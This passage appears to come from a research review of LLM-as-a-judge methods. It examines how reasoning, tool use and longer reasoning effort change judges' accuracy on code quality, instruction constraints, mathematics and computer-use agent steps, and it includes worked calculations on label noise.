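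Even these rough measures show that quality differs from correctness. Across the four models that Wakamatsu and colleagues tested, the average share of tests passed rose from 52.5% for the smallest model to 82.0% for the largest, while the average maintainability index fell from 71.1 to 65.3. When at least two models solved a task, the best and worst working solutions differed by 8.5 points on the index. Code can also do well on one aspect of quality and poorly on another. *SWE-CI* (2026) reports that on problems AI models solved, their code followed surface style rules better than human code but had a worse maintainability index.

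### How much could reviewers' disagreement hide?

If maintainers disagree about what they would accept, their decisions are noisy gold labels. METR's figures give a rough idea of how much of a real gain from reasoning this noise could hide. Suppose 50 of 100 changes deserve acceptance, and a maintainer accepts 68% of those and none of the others. The maintainer then labels 34 changes acceptable, all correctly, and 66 unacceptable, of which 16 (24%) deserve acceptance. As with other label errors, the observed gain in balanced accuracy is the true gain multiplied by 1 − 0.24, or 0.76.

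Maintainers presumably also accept some bad changes. If they accept 10% of them, 5 of the 39 changes marked as acceptable are bad and 16 of the 61 marked as unacceptable are good. The multiplier then falls to about 0.61, so a true gain of 15 points would appear as 9. If they accept 20% of bad changes, the multiplier falls to 0.49.

Disagreement on this scale could reduce the measured gain by between a quarter and a half. It could not reduce a 15-point gain to 1 or 2 points unless the judge and the maintainers made related mistakes. Disagreement alone would therefore be a poor explanation if researchers found a large gain on correctness and almost none on quality.

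The 68% figure comes from only 47 changes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. Maintainers may have rejected some of those changes because their project's standards have shifted since it first accepted the code. METR's adjustment also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad change. If they accept 10% of bad changes, an acceptance rate of 34% means that about 41% of the changes deserve to be accepted, not 50%.

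Yes-or-no decisions probably exaggerate the disagreement. The maintainers thought the human-written changes were on average 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the rejections must have been close calls. Asking separate questions with clear guidelines should also help raters agree. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, had three people rate each of 1,163 short descriptions of code. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their ratings of the Java descriptions scored 0.81 for content and 0.58 for conciseness, so even the conciseness ratings were far from random. In an older dataset of Java descriptions, agreement on content was only about 0.2.

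Labels based on tests have errors too. Before using a set of 230 Java problems, Crupi and colleagues found that the official solution failed its own tests on 20 of them. On another 26, a function that did nothing useful passed. The tests were therefore unreliable for a fifth of the set, although correctness is supposed to be the easiest criterion to verify. Comparing correctness with quality would be misleading if researchers corrected for label errors only on quality.

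### Checking or training?

Reasoning judges are clearly better than non-reasoning judges at assessing whether code is correct, but every account of why reasoning helps predicts this. The improvement in AceReason-Nemotron is the best sign here that training on mathematics and code contributes to the lead. It remains unclear whether that training improves judgments about code in general or only judgments about whether code works.

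Evidence from writing code hints at the narrower effect. Developers train models to write code that passes tests, and models have improved much more at this than at writing maintainable code. In METR's larger study, GPT-5, a reasoning model, was substantially weaker on code quality than the Claude models. If practice on programs improved every coding skill, we would expect quality to rise more closely with correctness. This is only indirect evidence about judges, because a model may recognise tidy code even if its training never rewarded it for writing any.

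Researchers could test the training and checking accounts directly by giving one judge a set of code changes like METR's, with reasoning on and off, and asking for separate verdicts on correctness, style rules and maintainability. Suppose reasoning adds 15 points on correctness. The subject version of the training account would predict a similar true gain on maintainability, though disagreement among maintainers might reduce the observed gain to about 9 points. The checking account might predict a true gain of 3 points, or about 2 observed. If reasoning changed a quarter of the verdicts, the standard error with 296 changes would be about 3 points, so a set of that size would be barely large enough to distinguish the two predictions.

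A large gain on maintainability would also fit the label account. To distinguish it from the training account, researchers would have to run the same test on a subject outside mathematics and code, such as letters.

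## What changes when the judge gets tools or more time to reason

Much of the evidence so far comes from comparing judges that differ in more than reasoning. Changing one thing about a single judge removes most of these other differences. For example, if giving a judge a word counter improves its verdicts on word limits but not on tone, then counting was the obstacle.

Researchers have tried three such changes: letting the judge search the web, letting it run code, and letting it reason for longer.

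| | Search | Running code | Longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving | Gains where the judge can look up the answer | Gains where a program can compute the answer | Gains on problems the judge can solve with more time |
| Checking | Gains on claims that a source can settle | Gains on counts, formats and test results in any kind of text | Gains on criteria that the material in front of the judge can settle |
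| Training, by subject | Little gain outside mathematics and code | Gains in mathematics and code only | Gains in mathematics and code only |

The label account doesn't predict which tool will help, but it does imply that longer reasoning should not make any criterion clearly worse.

### An agent that chooses its own tools

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) built an agent around ordinary judges that compare two responses. A language model first answers questions about each response, such as whether the text might benefit from running code, and its answers determine which of three tools the agent uses. A language model then reads the tools' findings, explains its reasoning and picks the better response. If no tool seems useful, the agent returns the original judge's verdict.

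The fact checker is a version of SAFE, the search-based method described earlier. The code tool runs programs and can write extra tests for them. The mathematics checker uses the same code interpreter with instructions to verify calculations.

For factual answers, the researchers generated 100 pairs and inserted one to three errors into one response of each pair. For code, they paired correct solutions to 310 competition problems with failed GPT-4 programs. For mathematics, they used 483 pairs from RewardMATH, an existing problem set. The table shows results for two kinds of judge. One was prompted only to pick the better response, while the other was given the longer ArenaHard prompt, which also instructs the judge to write its own answer first.

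| Agreement with the gold labels (%), judge alone → agent | Simple prompt | ArenaHard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 63 → 81 | 78 → 80 |
| Competition programming | 31 → 71 | 38 → 72 |
| RewardMATH | 75.4 → 92.8 | 87.9 → 92.6 |

All the judges used GPT-4o except the simple-prompt judge in the programming row, which used the older GPT-3.5. None of them was a reasoning judge as this report uses the term.

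The gain on code is large but partly reflects an unusual bias. Without tools, every judge preferred the faulty programs, perhaps because models favour text that resembles their own. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so 12 of the ArenaHard judge's 34 points could have come from losing that bias.

Tools helped less on a harder set of 116 school mathematics problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve. Each pair contained the correct answer and GPT-4o's wrong one. The agent agreed with the labels only about 56% of the time, and the ArenaHard judge did better without the agent. The solving account can explain the low scores, since the judge was the same model that had failed the problems. But a calculator should have helped if arithmetic was the only difficulty.

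Outside these subjects, the agent did worse than the original judges, by less than about 2 points on RewardBench's chat and safety pairs. It fell back on the original verdict for 73.9% of those pairs, which limited the loss. On simple coding tasks, where the GPT-4-class judges already scored above 97%, the agent scored up to 9 points lower than they did. Findeis and colleagues suggest that running the code introduced noise.

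They also inspected 30 chat and safety pairs that the agent had misjudged after using a tool. In 9 of them, it had chosen the wrong tool. On some safety pairs, for example, it checked the facts in both responses and chose the more accurate one, when it should have chosen the one that refused a dangerous request. Using a tool can evidently lead a judge to favour the criterion the tool measures, even when another criterion matters more. In 18 of the 30 pairs, the judge was wrong both with and without tools.

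### Missing evidence or missing reasoning?

On the factual answers, the ArenaHard prompt alone raised GPT-4o from 63% to 78% without any outside evidence. The agent's search added only 2 more points, which with 100 pairs could easily be chance. Most of the agent's advantage over the simple judge therefore came from a better procedure, or from a prompt that led the model to recall facts from its training. The questions concerned subjects such as the Leaning Tower of Pisa, which are well covered in training data. Search would probably matter more for obscure facts.

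Besides supplying evidence, the fact checker splits each response into claims and has the judge consider them one by one. Researchers could separate the two benefits by splitting the responses into claims with the search turned off. Findeis and colleagues ran the opposite test, giving GPT-4o web search and a code interpreter without the agent's step-by-step procedure. These tools alone did not notably improve GPT-4o's verdicts on any of the four datasets they tried. Sometimes the verdicts got worse, partly because GPT-4o stopped giving them in the required format.

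Code is different because the judge already has the problem and both programs. In principle, a model could work out what each program does by tracing it line by line. Running the program replaces that work, whereas a web search supplies a fact the judge could not have reached by reasoning. The 34-point gain on code therefore shows that these judges were bad at tracing programs, and reasoning might have fixed some of that too. The thinking judges in CodeJudgeBench did well without running any code, though on different problems.

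### Judges that learn to write their own checks

The judges above were not trained to use their tools. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen3 judges, which they call TIR-Judge, to write Python programs while reasoning, read the output and continue reasoning. The training set had about 26,000 examples covering mathematics, code, instruction following, general helpfulness and safety.

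The judge received the full reward for a correct verdict only if it also followed the required format and made at most three tool calls, all without errors. Otherwise, it received a tenth of the reward for a correct verdict. On safety and general helpfulness, running any code also reduced the reward to a tenth.

The table compares three judges: the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with thinking off, the same model with a code interpreter but no further training, and the version of TIR-Judge that learned without imitating a stronger model. Each judge chose between two responses.

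| Accuracy (%) | No tool | Tool, untrained | Tool, trained | Gain after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints a program can check (IFEval) | 58.4 | 60.8 | 80.8 | +22.4 |
| Mixed constraints (IFBench) | 61.3 | 52.5 | 68.9 | +7.6 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 80.2 | 85.2 | 94.0 | +13.8 |
| Correctness of code (CodeJudgeBench) | 60.8 | 54.9 | 69.3 | +8.5 |
| Knowledge (JudgeBench) | 65.4 | 64.1 | 66.0 | +0.6 |
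| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 57.3 | 56.0 | 58.5 | +1.2 |
| Chat (RewardBench) | 94.1 | 93.3 | 94.7 | +0.6 |
| Chat Hard (RewardBench) | 79.0 | 78.5 | 77.4 | −1.6 |
| Safety (RewardBench) | 85.8 | 86.2 | 88.8 | +3.0 |

The gain is largest on constraints that a program can check, and these appear in ordinary prose such as letters. That fits the checking account much better than the subject version of the training account. The gain on IFBench, which also contains many constraints that no program can check, is about a third as large. Xu and colleagues see this result as evidence that the skill generalises to such constraints. But they don't report the two kinds separately, so the judge could equally have improved only on the checkable ones.

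Training clearly mattered, because the untrained judge usually did no better with the tool and sometimes did much worse. But the training data also included more than 3,000 examples of checkable constraints, which may have improved the judge even without the tool. To test this, the researchers trained another judge on the same data with code execution disabled. The judge with the tool was consistently more accurate on reasoning and instruction following, while the text-only judge was slightly better on chat and safety. This is the study's fairest comparison, and it indicates that at least part of the gain came from running code.

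In one example, text-only reasoning fails at counting and comparing numbers. A user asks for a letter in capitals that contains the letter "o" at least 40 times. Both judges correctly identify the two things to check. TIR-Judge writes a few lines of Python and counts 58 occurrences in the first letter and 60 in the second. It also finds that the second letter is not all in capitals, so it picks the first. The ordinary Qwen3 judge counts without running code. It finds one "o" in "MY DEAREST FRIEND", which has none, and arrives at totals of 23 and 20. It then prefers the second letter because it wrongly treats 20 as more than 23.

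The ordinary judge had the right criteria but could not apply them. Larger text-only judges seem to have the same problem. Two 32-billion-parameter judges that other researchers trained to reason scored 94.3% and 95.4% on MATH, slightly above the much smaller TIR-Judge, but only 60.2% and 63.3% on the IFEval constraints. These lower scores suggest that writing out a check is not enough to carry it out correctly.

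This is a problem for a simple version of the checking account, which predicts a large gain from reasoning on word counts. It also seems to conflict with RubricEval, where reasoning models had their largest lead on constraints of form. Both results could hold if reasoning is good enough for checking the order or layout of a text but unreliable for exact counts. Neither dataset is detailed enough to confirm that.

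### Does a tool change the judge or the task?

One possible objection is that a tool changes the task as well as the judge. A judge that can run a program can read the output instead of predicting it. Its better score may then show only that Python counts accurately.

The objection is strong when the only result is a higher overall score, but weaker when the gain is confined to criteria the tool can check, because that pattern shows what the judge was missing. More general causes, such as longer responses or better training, should also improve verdicts on knowledge and chat. TIR-Judge gained 22 points on checkable constraints but less than 1 on knowledge questions, where a code interpreter cannot supply a missing fact.

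Some of this pattern comes from how the experiments were designed. TIR-Judge's reward discouraged it from using code on safety and general helpfulness, and Findeis and colleagues' agent usually reverted to the original judge outside its target subjects. The small gains on knowledge and science are more informative because TIR-Judge's reward did not discourage code there.

Xu and colleagues also tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no special training, both with and without code execution. Code execution raised its accuracy by 9.0 points on the IFEval constraints, from 75.0% to 84.0%, compared with 2.0 points on MATH and 2.1 on GPQA. Its accuracy fell from 95.0% to 90.9% on RewardBench's chat pairs. But Gemini failed to improve on CodeJudgeBench, where running code should have helped. The researchers report that it sometimes made too many tool calls and never reached a verdict. A judge can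 therefore fail to improve because it uses the tool badly, even when the criterion is checkable.

These experiments don't show directly why reasoning helps, because neither study varied reasoning and tools together. If reasoning helps by letting the judge check requirements, it should add much less to verdicts on a word limit once a program does the counting. If reasoning still helped just as much with the program, it would have to be helping in some other way, perhaps by getting the judge to notice the limit.

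### More reasoning about the same material

Changing how long a judge reasons avoids the sceptic's objection, because the judge still sees the same material. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *OSWorld-Pro*, a benchmark for computer-use agents, AI systems that operate a computer by clicking and typing. It has 305 tasks divided into 2,814 subgoals, such as adding a chart to a spreadsheet. Human annotators labelled every step an agent took.

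The judges came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, in which Sol is the largest model, Terra the middle one and Luna the smallest. Each judge received the full series of screenshots and actions in one request. For every step, it had to decide which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. These four criteria apply to the same material, like the separate criteria for the kettle note.

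| Macro-F1 (0–100), no reasoning → maximum effort | Sol | Terra | Luna | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoal targeted | 94.5 → 97.0 | 93.3 → 97.6 | 90.4 → 97.7 | 98.4 |
| Feasible | 67.5 → 61.9 | 65.2 → 62.0 | 58.9 → 58.9 | 91.6 |
| Progress made | 69.5 → 74.7 | 67.6 → 69.2 | 53.6 → 52.8 | 94.1 |
| Completed | 67.8 → 94.3 | 82.8 → 94.8 | 81.2 → 93.3 | 97.6 |
| Mean of the four | 74.8 → 82.0 | 77.2 → 80.9 | 71.0 → 75.7 | 95.4 |

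Reasoning helped most with judging completion, which a judge can often confirm from a screenshot of the finished chart or the saved file. It also brought all three judges close to the human reviewers on identifying the subgoal. It helped much less with judging progress, and Sol and Terra got worse at judging feasibility. None of the tasks are mathematical and only some involve code, so the subject version of the training account does not explain the gain on completion.

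These comparisons are less exact than they look because a judge's four scores cover different steps, and those steps change with the level of reasoning. Wang and colleagues score feasibility only on steps where the judge identified the right subgoal, progress only where feasibility was also right, and completion only where progress was right. Sol's gain of 26.5 points on completion also starts from an unusually low score, so the gain of about 12 points for the other two models is probably more typical.

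Low-effort reasoning sometimes produced lower scores than no reasoning. Terra's average fell from 77.2 without reasoning to 75.6 with low effort, and Luna's fell slightly, from 71.0 to 70.6, but Sol's rose from 74.8 to 78.4. Wang and colleagues suggest that too small an allowance for explicit reasoning may cut it short, while a model that doesn't write out its reasoning can still do some of it internally.

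Their token counts make this plausible. At low effort, Sol and Terra wrote only about 640 more tokens per task than without reasoning. An average task has 55 steps, so they had about 12 extra tokens per step to reach four verdicts. Even at maximum effort, Sol wrote only about 180 extra tokens per step. But the researchers did not test their explanation, and they ran each judge only once. In early experiments, the average score varied by no more than 0.6% across three runs, so Luna's small drop may be noise, but Terra's is harder to explain that way.

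The benefit of extra effort also depends on how much the judge already reasons. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the gold labels on 84.0% of 200 proofs both at its default setting and at high effort. High effort used about 10,400 reasoning tokens instead of 2,400 and cost four times as much. Ten verdicts changed, but the changes cancelled out. On another sample, the agreement of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b rose from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at the highest setting. Gemini already reasoned at length by default, so it may have had little left to gain. Even in mathematics, comparing some reasoning with more reasoning can miss most of the benefit.

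### Why feasibility got worse

Wang and colleagues point out that feasibility is somewhat subjective. For example, a menu option may seem not to exist until somebody opens the right submenu. They also found that Sol became less likely to call a subgoal infeasible as it reasoned more, from 9.7% of steps without reasoning to 5.1% at maximum effort, compared with 15.3% for the human annotators. The researchers conclude that reasoning makes the judge overestimate what is feasible.

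Bad labels are an unlikely cause. Two people labelling independently reached a chance-corrected agreement (Cohen's kappa) of 0.847 on feasibility. If each called about 15% of steps infeasible, they would agree on 74% by chance, so a kappa of 0.847 means they agreed on about 96%. So few random label errors could hide part of a gain but would not turn it into a loss. The human reviewers' score of 91.6 also shows that people can judge feasibility fairly consistently.

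Sol may not have become worse at recognising infeasible subgoals, only more reluctant to report them. Let h be the share of steps that humans call infeasible, p the share that the judge calls infeasible and t the share that both do. Then

macro-F1 = t/(p + h) + (1 − p − h + t)/(2 − p − h).

Without reasoning, h = 0.153, p = 0.097 and macro-F1 = 0.675, which gives t = 0.054. Sol thus caught about 35% of the infeasible steps and wrongly rejected 5% of the feasible ones. At maximum effort, it caught 21% and wrongly rejected 2%. The measure d′, used earlier to separate skill from strictness, barely changes, from 1.26 to 1.21. These figures are approximate because they assume that the published shares cover the same steps as the macro-F1 scores. They suggest that Sol was already too lenient and that reasoning mainly made it more so.

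The judge's instructions may have encouraged this. The annotators had a definition of feasibility that covered missing files, software faults and other obstacles. Under that definition, making a substitute for a missing file counted only if the substitute was a valid replacement. The judge was asked whether the subgoal was feasible but wasn't given the definition. A judge that thinks longer has more time to imagine a way around an obstacle. Without the definition, it has to supply its own criterion, and this kind of overthinking may lead it to choose a more generous one than the annotators used.

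Missing evidence probably matters too. A single screenshot may show that a subgoal was completed, but showing that something is impossible requires ruling out every other way of doing it. A person at the computer could open the remaining menus, but the judge has only the agent's screenshots, so it can't see a menu the agent never opened, however long it reasons.

Reasoning can sometimes help a judge notice what is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tests whether judges notice what AI-written clinical notes leave out. On 151 pairs, a judge given the same prompt scored 0.546 without reasoning and 0.669 with high reasoning effort, a gain of 0.123 (95% interval 0.059 to 0.189). However, the limit on the judge's output also rose from 1,024 to 12,000 tokens, and the lower limit may have left too little room for the checks that the prompt required.

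Feasibility can therefore be checked in principle, but perhaps not from the screenshots and instructions these judges received. Adding the annotators' definition to the prompt would test whether the judges were using a different standard. Letting them open the menus would test whether they lacked evidence. If longer reasoning still lowered their scores after both changes, overthinking would be the more likely explanation.
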